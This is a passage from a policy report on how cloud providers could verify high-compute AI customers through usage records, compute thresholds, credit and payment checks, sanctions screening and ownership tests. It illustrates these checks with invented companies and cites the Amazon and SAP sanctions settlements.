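A large customer can negotiate for its provider to keep less detailed usage records. OpenAI rents "bare metal" from CoreWeave, meaning whole physical machines without the layer of provider software that usually divides them between customers. Their agreement bars CoreWeave from compiling statistics about the operation of the service, except those related to how well CoreWeave performs its obligations. The exceptions include uptime, error rates, security events and "capacity utilization", but these statistics must not expose OpenAI's data or confidential information.

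### Training a model or running one

Several proposals apply only to training, so a provider would want to know whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one for users. It can find some clues in the usage record. A large training run typically occupies thousands of closely connected chips that start and stop together, and it lasts for weeks. Every so often, the chips send a burst of data to storage to save a copy of the unfinished model. A model that serves the public usually runs on many smaller groups of machines, often in several regions, and gets busier when its users are awake.

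These patterns are less distinct than they used to be. Some training methods have a model write huge numbers of answers and then learn from their scores, so running the model makes up much of the training run. A company may also run a finished model overnight on millions of stored documents, which keeps the chips as steadily busy as training would. And if a customer has reserved chips around the clock, its bill will be flat however it uses them.

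The choice of chip also does not show whether a customer is training or deploying models. The name of AWS's Trainium chip suggests training, but Pinterest will use Trainium and other chips "to train and deploy models at scale", according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented AWS in the Pinterest deal.

Anthropic's accounts show how hard it is to divide computing spending by use, even with information from inside the company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That category includes both training runs and staff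 use of Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. A provider that rents Anthropic only some of the chips it uses would have less information.

Customers who buy ready-made AI tools reveal more about their work through their bills. A pricing addendum between Snap and Google lists discounts on a machine-learning service and an image-recognition service, as well as on ordinary machines and storage. The provider can tell from a charge for image recognition what kind of task the customer was doing. Developers of very large models tend to rent machines and install their own software, so the provider can learn less about their tasks from their bills.

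The provider could confirm its guess only by looking at the customer's work, which its contracts mostly prevent. Google may review Snap's applications and data if it has a reasonable, good-faith belief that Snap is breaking the acceptable use policy, but only as far as necessary to find out. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess OpenAI's data to identify information subject to specific legal requirements. A bill that looks like training would not normally be grounds for suspicion, because these customers rent the chips to train models.

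Even a correct guess would leave most of item 9 unanswered. If Velden switched from batteries to proteins, it could use the same chips for the same number of hours, and the usage record would look much the same.

### Two thresholds and one cluster

The rules and proposals measure "a lot of computing" in two ways. The 2026 remote-access rule uses the chips' capacity, while SB 1047 used the number of operations used to train a model, which also depends on how long the chips run and how busy they are.

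Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830, so 758 of these chips reach the rule's threshold of 12,000,000.

To estimate a year's operations, multiply the number of chips by their speed, the number of seconds in a year, and the share of full speed they achieve in practice. At 40 percent, a plausible figure for a well-run training job, the calculation is

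758 × 989.5 trillion × 31.5 million × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that SB 1047 required for a covered model. Over the year, the same chips would use 6.64 million chip-hours. H100 prices vary by provider and contract length, but at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, the total would be about $20 million. Each extra dollar per hour would add $6.6 million.

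Velden's cluster is larger, and Velden wants it for two years.

| | 758 H100s for one year | Velden's 4,000 H100s for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 12.0 million TPP | 63.3 million TPP |
| Chip-hours | 6.64 million | 70.1 million |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $19.9 million | $210 million |
| Operations at 40 percent of full speed | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.99 × 10²⁵ |

The provider can work out the capacity figures before either customer switches on a machine, because the order form lists the number and type of chips. The order may come long before the capacity is used. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic attributes some of its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If Velden were a restricted company, the provider could tell from its order alone that it needed more than five times the threshold. A contract that committed Velden to spend $210 million without naming the chips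 would be less useful to the provider, since Velden could spend the money on storage.

The contract can also rule out some customers under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even at full speed, 758 H100s would perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in a year. Using less precise 8-bit numbers could double that total, but it would still be less than half the threshold.

Velden is harder to classify. Over its two years, it would perform just under 10²⁶ operations if its chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, and just over if they ran at 41 percent. The provider cannot know in advance which total Velden will reach. The invoice won't show it afterwards either, because a customer with reserved chips pays for them whether they are busy or idle. The provider would need measurements of how hard the chips had worked, such as their power use. It would also need to know whether Velden had used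 all those operations to train one model or several smaller ones, since SB 1047 set its threshold for a single model.

The conversion from chip-hours to operations that Egan and Heim rely on therefore gives only a rough estimate. That is enough for most customers, who will be far above or far below any sensible threshold. For a customer near the threshold, the provider would have to combine the bills with technical measurements and ask the customer what it had trained.

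### Splitting the work

These calculations assume that the provider has added up everything the customer rents. Suppose two subsidiaries of a restricted company each rent 379 H100s from the same provider. Each has about 6 million TPP, half the threshold. If both buy under one group contract, the provider can add them together from its billing records. If they have different names and open separate accounts, the provider has to discover that they belong to the same group before it can follow Katten's advice to track computing by customer group.

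Existing contract terms do not help much when a customer splits its chips between accounts. Google's agreement with Snap forbids using several accounts to act as one only if the customer does so improperly to avoid paying fees. A company that divided its chips between accounts but paid every bill in full would not obviously break that rule. The provider might still notice that two accounts shared an office network or a technical contact, and its fraud department may already look for such links, but it might not pursue them if both customers were paying on time.

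Large customers routinely use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Snap made commitments to Google and AWS within the same two weeks. Anthropic rents from SpaceX and CoreWeave as well as from three hyperscalers. CoreWeave's capacity will help it "build and deploy" its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to Google is the largest of its three to hyperscalers, but it makes up less than a quarter of the $518 billion that Reuters reported.

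Anthropic's providers can learn about one another from the news and securities filings. For instance, the programmer Simon Willison posted a passage from SpaceX's filing that names the two sites Anthropic is renting, Colossus and Colossus II (Willison, 2026). Velden is privately owned and might never file anything. Its sales contacts may know which other companies bid for the work, but they would not receive those companies' usage records.

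A customer would find it hard to split a training run between two clouds at the same time, because the chips constantly exchange results and the connection between the clouds would slow them down. Using one cloud after the other is much easier. Velden could train its model with one provider for a year, save the unfinished model, and continue with another provider for a second year. Each provider would count about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would have reason to think, from its own records, that the total was twice that.

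Providers could catch this by comparing records, but US antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what providers may share. Confidentiality clauses are another obstacle. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires both companies to keep even its existence confidential. Unless a law or court order required disclosure, CoreWeave would need OpenAI's consent to tell another provider how many chips OpenAI was renting.

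## Credit checks and payment records

Under AWS's standard invoice terms, a customer has 30 days to pay each bill. At $3 per chip-hour, Velden's 4,000 chips would cost about $8.6 million a month. The first month's payment might not arrive until the end of the second month, when Velden would owe about $17 million. Before the cluster starts, the provider's finance department wants some assurance that Velden will pay.

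The file a provider builds for credit checks is the obvious place to look for item 8, the customer's means of payment and source of funds. It usually contains good evidence of how the customer pays, but may contain no evidence of where the money comes from.

### Being able to pay and where the money came from

A customer is creditworthy if it is likely to pay its bills in full and on time. Anti-money-laundering checks examine where its money comes from. HMRC's *Source of funds and source of wealth*, guidance for the UK tax authority's inspectors, distinguishes the source of funds for a particular transaction from the source of wealth, or how the customer built up everything it has.

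The Law Society of the Northwest Territories' *Source of Funds* (2026), written for lawyers in that Canadian territory, gives a property sale and a bank loan as examples of a source of funds. Lawyers must ask organisations as well as individuals about the source of their funds.

Suppose Velden pays its March bill out of $250 million that investors put into its Singapore parent last year. The investment is the source of funds, whichever account the payment comes from. The investors' source of wealth is how they became rich enough to invest. The finance department mainly wants to know whether enough of the $250 million is left to pay for April.

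The answer to that last question can be reassuring for the wrong reasons, because a company with a wealthy backer who wants to stay hidden may be a better credit risk than an honest company that is running out of cash.

### How a provider decides whether to extend credit

The published conditions for paying by invoice are modest. On one page, Google Cloud requires a company to have been registered for at least a year and to expect to spend at least $40,000 a year. Velden's cluster would run up a bill that size in less than three and a half hours. Google's *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account* instead requires past spending of $3,500 a month for the last three months or $40,000 over the last twelve. It also requires the company name on the billing profile to match the registered legal name exactly. Both pages state that other requirements may apply.

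Microsoft asks for more from customers who want to pay by wire transfer. According to Microsoft's *Pay for your Azure subscription by wire transfer*, a customer must have been with the company for at least six months, owe nothing, and spend above a minimum that varies by location. The customer then submits its registered name and address, tax number, website, year of establishment and a finance department contact. It must also attach a legal document showing its name and address, such as a certificate of incorporation, and its account details should match the document. Microsoft collects all this for billing, but it gives the company documentary evidence for item 1 and part of item 2.

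According to a Microsoft page about its business products generally, a "baseline verification" comes first, followed by an automated credit check. If the automated check gives no immediate answer, staff review the application and may ask for more information. This review can take up to seven business days. The common reasons for refusal are an account that is too new and an unpaid balance.

These procedures are for customers who signed up on their own. If a customer signed up through a Microsoft representative, its account is already set to pay by wire transfer, and Microsoft tells it to skip the steps. Velden would probably be in that group. Hyperscalers presumably check a customer's credit more closely before letting it owe $17 million than they would for a $40,000 account, but they do not publish how.

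Cloud providers probably use much of the fairly standard evidence that credit departments in other industries use. This includes trade references, in which another supplier reports how long it has dealt with the customer and whether the customer pays on time. It also includes commercial credit files, which companies such as Dun & Bradstreet compile from public registers, court records and suppliers' reports of late payment. These files often list a company's parent and subsidiaries. AWS says it exchanges information with other companies to reduce credit risk, so some of what it knows about a customer may come from that customer's other suppliers.

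For a larger amount of credit, Microsoft may ask for audited financial statements. If it receives no financial information, or the figures are too weak for the credit requested, it may ask for a security deposit or a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not. A parent company can also guarantee payment. The provider can avoid the risk by having the customer pay in advance.

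| Evidence or security | What it says about payment | Identity or corporate family | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice application | Past or expected spending | Legal name and address, sometimes with a document | No |
| Trade references | Whether other suppliers get paid | Confirms that the business trades | No |
| Commercial credit file | Payment record, debts, court judgments | Registration, directors, often the parent | Rarely |
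| Audited accounts | Income, cash and debts | Usually the parent and major subsidiaries | Often, in broad terms |
| Deposit or prepayment | Money already in hand | Name on the sending account | No |
| Standby letter of credit | A bank will pay | Name of the customer's bank | No |
| Parent guarantee | A second company will pay | Names a parent and its signatory | Only if the parent supplies accounts |

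In the lower half of the table, deposits and prepayments make up for missing financial information, so a customer that cannot or will not explain its finances can pay up front instead. This is reasonable for a provider worried about unpaid bills, but a bank looking for dirty money would be suspicious of a new company that answered questions about its accounts by offering a large sum in advance.

A parent guarantee gives the provider the most new information about the corporate family, because the provider has to identify the parent and check that it can pay. But the provider only needs a guarantor with money, which may not be the company at the top of the group. Velden's Singapore holding company could sign an acceptable guarantee without disclosing who controls it.

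### A listed company with audited accounts

Pinterest, an AWS customer, is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so anyone can read its accounts. They include a cash flow statement, which lists the money a company made from its business separately from the money it borrowed or raised by selling shares. An analyst who read the accounts only to check whether Pinterest could pay would also learn that its money comes mainly from advertising.

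For a profitable public company, the credit file nearly establishes the source of funds. An outside auditor has examined the figures, and HMRC lists audited accounts showing business profits among the documents its inspectors may see as evidence of wealth. The accounts would not show which advertiser's money funded a particular payment, but few regulators would want that from such a company.

The evidence is weaker when the customer is a small subsidiary of a listed group. Group accounts combine hundreds of companies, so they show that the group has money but not which part of it is paying for the chips. The provider would also need evidence that the subsidiary belongs to the group, which a guarantee from the listed parent would supply.

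### A start-up that pays in advance

Suppose Velden is 18 months old and has no audited accounts. Its only revenue comes from two pilot projects with battery makers. The provider asks Velden to pay for each quarter in advance, and about $26 million arrives from Dublin before the first quarter begins. The finance department approves the account, since Velden owes nothing and the provider can stop the service if the next payment is late.

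By then the provider knows Velden's bank and the name on the account. It may have a balance sheet listing $250 million of share capital, possibly without the shareholders' names. A bank statement would show a transfer to the Dublin account from the Singapore parent, but not the investors behind the parent. The provider would have made the same credit decision even if one investor had put in most of the money in return for a say over what Velden trains.

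The standard form of prepayment requires even less information. AWS's *Using Advance Pay* (2026) describes a service, still in preview and open to selected customers, that holds money and uses it to pay invoices as they fall due. Customers of the US company can add funds from "any personal or business bank account with a US branch location". AWS would have a record of the transfer, but could learn little from the US branch about where the money came from. A $26 million prepayment would more likely have its own contract, with terms that outsiders cannot see.

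The checks Velden's bank has already made on the money are not enough. The bank may well have asked for the investment agreements when $250 million arrived, but it does not share them. It was also looking for crime, and a lawful investment can still matter to someone deciding whether a company should have 4,000 AI chips, for example if the investor is a fund controlled from a country on the restricted list.

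The provider could easily find out more. Malta's anti-money-laundering authority accepts contracts together with bank statements as evidence of a company's financial health when the company has no audited accounts (FIAU, 2022). AUSTRAC, the Australian equivalent, advised in now-archived guidance that a business could use information it had collected for other purposes, ask the customer for a formal declaration, and search the news and commercial databases. A press report on Velden's last funding round might name the main investor. The credit file would be a good starting point for these checks if the provider had a reason to look further.

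### A subsidiary whose affiliate pays the bills

The third customer is Calder Systems, another invented company. A larger group set it up recently and has not told the provider about the connection. Calder has an office, two employees and an Irish tax number. Another company in the group, with a different name and an account in another country, pays its bills.

Calder is too new to pay by invoice, so it starts small. According to AWS's *Managing ACH direct debit*, a customer can add a US bank account by hand once its AWS account is 60 days old and it has paid one invoice and at least $100 over the past year. If the customer instead links the bank account through its bank, AWS can confirm that the customer owns it. That check would expose the affiliate if Calder claimed the affiliate's bank account as its own.

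A wire transfer need not involve any such check. Microsoft asks customers to quote the invoice number and send the exact amount, which is enough for a clerk or software to match the payment to the bill. The sender's name normally appears on the provider's bank statement too, but nobody needs it to mark the invoice as paid. HMRC tells its inspectors to ask whether a business treats payment from an account not in the customer's name as a risk. A cloud provider that has never had to answer that question could hold the affiliate's name for years without anyone noticing.

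Meanwhile, the affiliate's punctual payments become Calder's credit history. After six months of punctual payments and enough spending, Calder could meet Microsoft's published conditions on payment history. It would still have to pass a credit check, but much of the evidence in its favour would be payments made by another company.

A company can also pay another's bill openly. In November 2025, AWS launched Billing Transfer for customers that manage bills across several organisations (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Transfer billing management to external accounts*, the paying company must use its own AWS management account to invite the customer to hand over its bill. If the customer accepts, the payer receives the invoices from the first day of an agreed month, while the customer keeps full control of its machines. In some cases the payer can pass the bills on to a third company.

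Resellers and large corporate groups have ordinary reasons to want this. If Calder used it, AWS would know which account ran the chips and which account paid for them, which would leave a better record than an unexplained wire transfer. But the instructions include no step for the two companies to explain how they are related. AWS also applies the payer's tax and payment settings to the transferred bills, so a reviewer who looked only at Calder's invoices could mistake the payer's country for Calder's.

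### Dependence on a few very large customers

Some AI developers have committed to pay their providers so much that the providers have their own strong reasons to investigate how these customers will pay. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent, or about $280 billion, of its $625 billion commercial backlog, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. Oracle reported in September 2025 that its backlog had reached $455 billion after it signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers. CoreWeave disclosed in its March 2025 prospectus that 62 percent of its revenue in the previous year came from Microsoft, and 77 percent from its two largest customers combined.

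The commitments in Anthropic's stock market filing far exceed what the company could pay from its current income. The providers are relying on Anthropic's future sales, future investors, or both.

A provider in that position has strong reason to study the developer's funding, and some providers are themselves investors. A credit analyst wants to know whether the next funding round will be large enough and arrive in time. The investors' names matter mostly as a guide to whether they will provide the money they have promised. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the analyst could probably learn who the main investors are from press coverage of their funding rounds.

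This commercial interest is weak even for some customers well above the minimum size that concerns regulators. Velden's $210 million over two years is about 0.03 percent of Microsoft's backlog. A customer just over the threshold in the November 2026 rule might spend only about $20 million a year, and a hyperscaler could lose that much on a bad debt without its shareholders noticing.

Even for the largest customers, backlog and revenue figures measure only how much a provider stands to lose. They do not show which documents Microsoft or Oracle requested, whether anyone traced the money behind a funding round, or whether the findings were shared outside the finance department. The published figures would look the same whether a provider spent months investigating each of a developer's investors or negotiated a large deposit and asked very little.

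## Sanctions-list and export-list screening

US law bars providers from serving some customers. The compliance team carries out restricted-party screening before Velden's account opens, which covers item 7, the customer's status on government lists. Neither the 2024 proposal nor SB 1047 nor the November 2026 rule separately requires this information, probably because sanctions law already gives every US provider a reason to check.

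### Why sanctions law covers cloud services

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most US sanctions. Its best-known list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), names people and organisations that US companies may do almost no business with. Other sanctions apply to whole places, so a US company needs permission for most dealings with anyone in Iran or North Korea, even someone who is not on a list.

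These rules cover services as well as goods, so they apply to cloud providers even if they ship nothing. The Iran regulations also prohibit selling a service to a customer in a third country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the service is specifically for Iran. OFAC can penalise a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. No general rule specifies which searches providers must run, but a provider that ran none could avoid violations only by chance.

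### Computing capacity and export law

BIS keeps its own export-control lists, including the Entity List, which restrict what listed parties can receive. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat rented computing as something a customer received.

BIS (2009) answered a company's questions in an advisory opinion. The company had explained that a cloud provider cannot see which programs its customers run. BIS replied that supplying computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because the provider sends the customer no equipment, software or technology. It also concluded that the provider is not the exporter of any results the customer sends abroad, and that it does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

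Under the opinion, a provider that sends a customer software or technical instructions that are not publicly available may still be exporting them. US companies also need a licence for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This restriction covers cloud computing, but a provider that cannot see its customers' work will seldom have that knowledge. BIS added that OFAC's rules might still require a licence.

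BIS applied the same reasoning in two later opinions. Its index, *Advisory Opinions*, dates the first to January 2011 and gives its subject as "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national. BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export of its customers' data merely by employing foreign IT staff. The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with foreign customers who use software on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software but said there might be an export of technology.

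The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the first two opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance with the cloud user. As a result, a company on the Entity List could apparently rent chips from a US cloud provider without an export licence, although it could not have bought the same chips. To address this gap, Egan and Heim suggested barring such companies from large rentals.

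The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on sending chips to the same companies. WilmerHale describes it as a significant exception to the 2009 advice. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The 2009 advice therefore still seems to apply to small rentals, ordinary servers and data centres inside the United States.

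BIS has also made screening a condition of some chip exports. Its January 2026 licensing policy, published in the Federal Register, requires recipients in China or Macau of certain chips to have rigorous KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

### Which lists and which details

Most large companies buy screening software that searches dozens of lists at once, including those of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The consequences of a match depend on the list.

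| US list | Publisher | What a true match means |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List | OFAC | The provider must refuse service and freeze any property of the party that it holds |
| Entity List | BIS | Exports of controlled items to the party usually need a licence, but renting computing to it may not |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | The party has lost its export privileges, and others may not help it get round the ban |
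| Unverified List | BIS | BIS could not confirm that the party is genuine, so exporters must take extra steps |

Cloud providers have good reason to search the BIS lists even where the 2009 opinion still protects them. They also supply software and technical help, and sometimes install their own hardware on a customer's premises, any of which can involve an export. A provider may also prefer not to have a company on the Entity List as a customer.

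The software compares the details someone has entered against the lists. For Velden, those details would normally include the Irish company's name and address, and perhaps the name of the person who signed the contract. The lists give known aliases, addresses and, for many individuals, a date of birth, which help distinguish people with the same name. The software will not search for Velden's Singapore parent unless someone has entered its name.

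If the compliance team screens only account holders, it could also clear Calder even if the affiliate that pays its bills is listed. The banks that handle the transfer screen it too, so a payment from a company on the SDN List would probably fail. But a company on the Entity List can still use a bank, so its payment could go through.

### How close a match has to be

Names on the lists often come from languages with non-Latin scripts and have several English spellings. Companies also misspell their own names, abbreviate them or change them slightly to avoid detection. Screening software therefore scores how similar a customer's name is to each listed name and flags any score above a set threshold.

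One simple method counts the letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other. It divides the count by the length of the longer name, including spaces, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose "Harvik Metals", an invented company, is on a sanctions list, and five customers apply for accounts. Three of them are the listed company, using different spellings.

| Name on the application | The listed company? | Changes | Score |
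|---|---|---|---|
| Harvik Metals | Yes | 0 | 100% |
| Harwik Metals | Yes | 1 | 92% |
| Harris Metals | No | 2 | 85% |
| Harwich Metals | No | 3 | 79% |
| Kharvyk Metal | Yes | 3 | 77% |

With a threshold of 90 percent, the software catches two of the three disguises and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent adds a false alarm about Harris Metals and catches nothing new. At 75 percent, the software catches Kharvyk Metal but also flags both innocent companies. No threshold separates the disguised names from the innocent ones, because an innocent name can look more like the listed name than a disguised one does.

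Commercial products do better than this by comparing how names sound, ignoring words such as "Limited", and taking addresses into account. They still need a threshold for what counts as a match, and OFAC does not prescribe one.

The work a low match threshold creates for analysts depends on how many customers the provider screens. If it screens a million accounts and the software wrongly flags one in 500, analysts have 2,000 cases to clear, which takes 333 hours at ten minutes each. If the same provider has 500 high-compute customers and sets their threshold so low that the software wrongly flags one in ten, clearing those 50 cases takes a little over eight hours. A provider can therefore set a much lower threshold for customers like Velden than for its customers as a whole, although the hyperscalers have published nothing that shows whether they do this.

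### Location, human review and rescreening

Screening for customers in embargoed places requires different evidence. The provider can check the country in a customer's address, but the customer could enter a false one. It can also use geolocation, which estimates where a connection comes from by looking up its IP address in a database, and block connections from places such as Iran.

Geolocation catches people who make no effort to hide their location. A user in Tehran can appear to be in Frankfurt by connecting through a virtual private network, which passes the traffic through a computer there. The databases also go out of date as internet companies reassign addresses. If one of Velden's engineers logged in while visiting Tehran, the provider could block the connection, but the engineer's location wouldn't show who controls Velden.

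When the software flags a name, an analyst compares the other details. If Harris Metals has a different registration number, founding date and address from the listed company, the analyst clears the match and should record why. Many systems then suppress that alert so that nobody has to clear it every night, but this can hide a real match if the government later adds Harris Metals itself to a list.

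If a match to the SDN List is real, the provider must refuse or stop the service and generally report to OFAC within ten business days. A match to the Entity List raises a legal question about what the provider plans to supply.

A clean search result also goes out of date. OFAC and BIS add names throughout the year, so companies usually rescreen existing customers whenever a list changes. They should also rescreen when a customer changes its name or address. A takeover of Velden's Singapore parent would probably change neither, so nothing in the account would prompt a new search. Even if a search ran, it would use the old details and find no match.

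### The Amazon settlement of 2020

Companies rarely describe their screening in public, so some of the best evidence comes from cases where it failed. In July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to settle apparent violations of several sanctions programmes. According to OFAC's enforcement release (2020), people in Crimea, Iran and Syria had placed orders on Amazon's websites between November 2011 and October 2018. Amazon had also served people on the SDN List and people working for or located in sanctioned countries' embassies and other missions.

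Amazon already held much of the information it needed to screen its customers. Some customers gave a delivery address in "Yalta, Krimea", but Amazon's screening software flagged neither the city nor the unusual spelling of Crimea. It also let through orders addressed to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred instances, it missed people on the SDN List whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

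The simple method above would score "Krimea" as an 83 percent match for "Crimea", since one letter in six differs, so a threshold above 83 percent could explain why the screening missed it. A high threshold cannot explain why the screening also missed correctly spelled names, which would have scored 100 percent. OFAC found that Amazon had not properly reviewed addresses, customer names or common variations of them.

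OFAC doesn't give the total number of violations, but it values the transactions at about $269,000. It also says Amazon reported 362 Crimea transactions too late, which cancelled the permission it had relied on to make them. The law allowed a penalty of more than $1 billion, but Amazon paid half the value of the transactions because it had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious.

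OFAC's case against Amazon was mainly about cheap retail goods and services. OFAC's release does not mention AWS or cloud computing, so the violations are not evidence about AWS's screening. As part of the settlement, Amazon agreed to improve its automatic screening, build its own lists of risky terms and keep its map of sanctioned IP addresses up to date. OFAC says the screening changes were designed for Amazon's retail business. AWS may have adopted some of them, but the release does not show that it did.

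### The SAP settlement of 2021

The German software company SAP agreed to pay $2,132,174 over 190 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions between 2013 and 2018, according to OFAC (2021). The transactions were worth about $3.7 million. Thirteen were sales of software licences, 169 were sales of maintenance and updates, and eight were sales of cloud subscriptions.

Only about 4 percent of the violations concerned cloud services, and OFAC does not give their value separately. Those eight sales were subscriptions to finished business software that ran on SAP's systems. None is described as a rental of computing capacity, which is what a high-compute customer buys.

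Resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold SAP software licences and maintenance to companies outside Iran, which passed the software on to users inside the country. Checking the buyers' addresses would not have flagged these sales. But some people downloaded the software from Iranian IP addresses, as SAP's investigation later confirmed from its data.

SAP's auditors had warned in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that the company was not checking those addresses, and the 2010 finding went to the executive board. SAP began screening by IP location in 2015, although the US company that delivered its downloads could have done so years earlier. Between 2011 and 2016, SAP also received whistleblower reports of sales to Iranian front companies but did not investigate them adequately. Better software would not have solved the whole problem, because some SAP managers knew where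 the products were going and one group of employees travelled to Iran to win sales.

The cloud sales came from two US subsidiaries, among the cloud companies SAP had begun buying in 2011. The buyers were outside Iran but gave their own employees or customers there access to the software. Checks before and after the purchases had shown that some of the companies had no sanctions controls. SAP let them keep operating separately and left a small export compliance team to supervise them. Some of the companies resisted because they did not think sanctions compliance was necessary, and SAP did not properly fix the problem until September 2017.

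SAP paid more to other US agencies over the same conduct, and those payments also satisfied its debt to OFAC. BIS's share was $3.29 million, and SAP agreed to three compliance audits over three years, according to BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). The 2009 opinion did not protect SAP's downloads because they sent software to the user.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SAP Enforcement Action Underscores Importance of Ensuring Compliance Programs Address Considerations* (2021) notes that OFAC had already criticised two digital-currency companies, BitPay and BitGo, for failing to use location screening and IP blocking. In 2023 Microsoft reached its own sanctions and export settlement, largely over software sold through resellers. Although Microsoft is a hyperscaler, its settlement, like SAP's, is better evidence of how companies track software users than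 of how they vet customers who rent thousands of chips.

High-compute customers may be easier to screen than the customers in these cases. Amazon processes too many transactions, billions of them, for a person to read every address, but a provider signing a contract with Velden can have someone read every line. That person would notice "Krimea", but would be no more likely than the software to spot an Iranian user whom Velden had allowed onto its cluster through a server in Dublin.

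### What a clean result means

Suppose the compliance team recorded that it screened Velden on 3 March and found no match. Strictly, this means none of the names the team entered scored above the match threshold against any entry on the lists it searched that day. If the team chose sensible settings, this is good evidence that the Irish company itself is not on those lists.

A clean screening result does not show where a customer has its headquarters. Most companies in China are not on any US sanctions or export list, and China is not under a general US embargo, as Iran is. An unlisted battery maker in Shanghai would therefore pass even if it gave its correct name and address, although the November 2026 rule would treat it as restricted.

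A provider could add a simple check for addresses in Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries. This would catch the battery maker if it signed in its own name, but miss it if it signed through a subsidiary in Dublin. To find the connection, the provider would need information about the parent that a search of the lists does not supply.

OFAC's restrictions also apply to companies that listed parties own by half or more, even if those companies are not listed themselves. BIS (2025) suspended a similar rule for the Entity List until November 2026. A provider that searched only for the subsidiary's name could find no match for a company it may not legally serve.

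The search also doesn't cover Velden's plans. Governments list companies for what they have done or who they belong to, usually after an investigation, so a company set up last month to do something dangerous will almost certainly pass.

A later reviewer also needs to know which names the team searched. If the file contains only "Velden, no match, 3 March", the reviewer cannot tell whether the team looked up the Singapore parent, the director who signed the contract or the company that pays the bills. The team would have to run the search again, starting with a list of the companies and people behind Velden.

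## Who owns and controls the customer

Items 4, 5 and 6 cover a customer's directors and senior managers, its beneficial owners, and its ultimate parent, including where that parent has its headquarters. A provider could start this list for Velden in an afternoon using Ireland's company register, which names the directors of the company that signed the contract and lists the holding company in Singapore as its shareholder.

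To go further, the provider has to decide what counts as owning a company. US rules use four different tests for this, and the result of one may not help with the others.

### Four questions about ownership

Anti-money-laundering rules are used to identify the people who own or control a company. Egan and Heim use a test of 25 percent ownership or substantial control, taken from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The 2024 proposal uses the same test. The control part covers people whose voting power exceeds their ownership stake. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, owns well under a quarter of Meta but has a majority of the votes because his shares carry extra votes.

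OFAC's 50 percent rule applies to companies in which sanctioned parties together own at least half. BIS issued a similar rule in September 2025, usually called the Affiliates Rule. It would extend export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties that are on the Entity List, on a separate list of military end users, or under certain sanctions. According to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), stakes of 30 and 20 percent held by two listed parties would be enough. Neither rule counts control without ownership. According to Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025), a company does not become restricted because it owns a listed one.

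The rules on advanced chips depend on which company is the customer's ultimate parent and where that parent is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied this test to chip exports since November 2023. It kept the test in force when it declined to enforce a broader set of chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The November 2026 rule applies the same test to remote access. A company's headquarters is ordinarily where its senior managers work, which may be far from where it is registered.

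| Question | What counts | Legal source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people own or control the company? | 25 percent or substantial control | FinCEN's reporting rule; the 2024 proposal | Some foreign companies still report; the proposal is not law |
| Do listed parties own half of it? | 50 percent between them | OFAC's 50 percent rule; BIS's Affiliates Rule | OFAC's rule applies; BIS has suspended its own |
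| Which company is the ultimate parent? | The top of the chain of ownership | BIS's chip rules of 2023 and 2026 | In force |
| Where is that parent headquartered? | Macau or a Country Group D:5 country | The same chip rules | In force |

The ownership checks that BIS expects under the November 2026 rule go beyond all four questions because they have no minimum percentage. Read literally, they cover a shareholder in Shanghai who owns 1 percent of the customer. Nobody could compile a complete list of such shareholders for a publicly traded company, whose shareholders change throughout the day.

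### One company and four answers

The answers can differ widely, as they do for Calder Systems, the new Irish company whose affiliate pays its bills. Suppose Inês Duarte, an engineer in Lisbon, runs Calder and owns 40 percent of it. Orrin Holdings, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Singapore, owns the other 60 percent and the affiliate. Two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 20 percent of Orrin, and hundreds of small investors own the rest.

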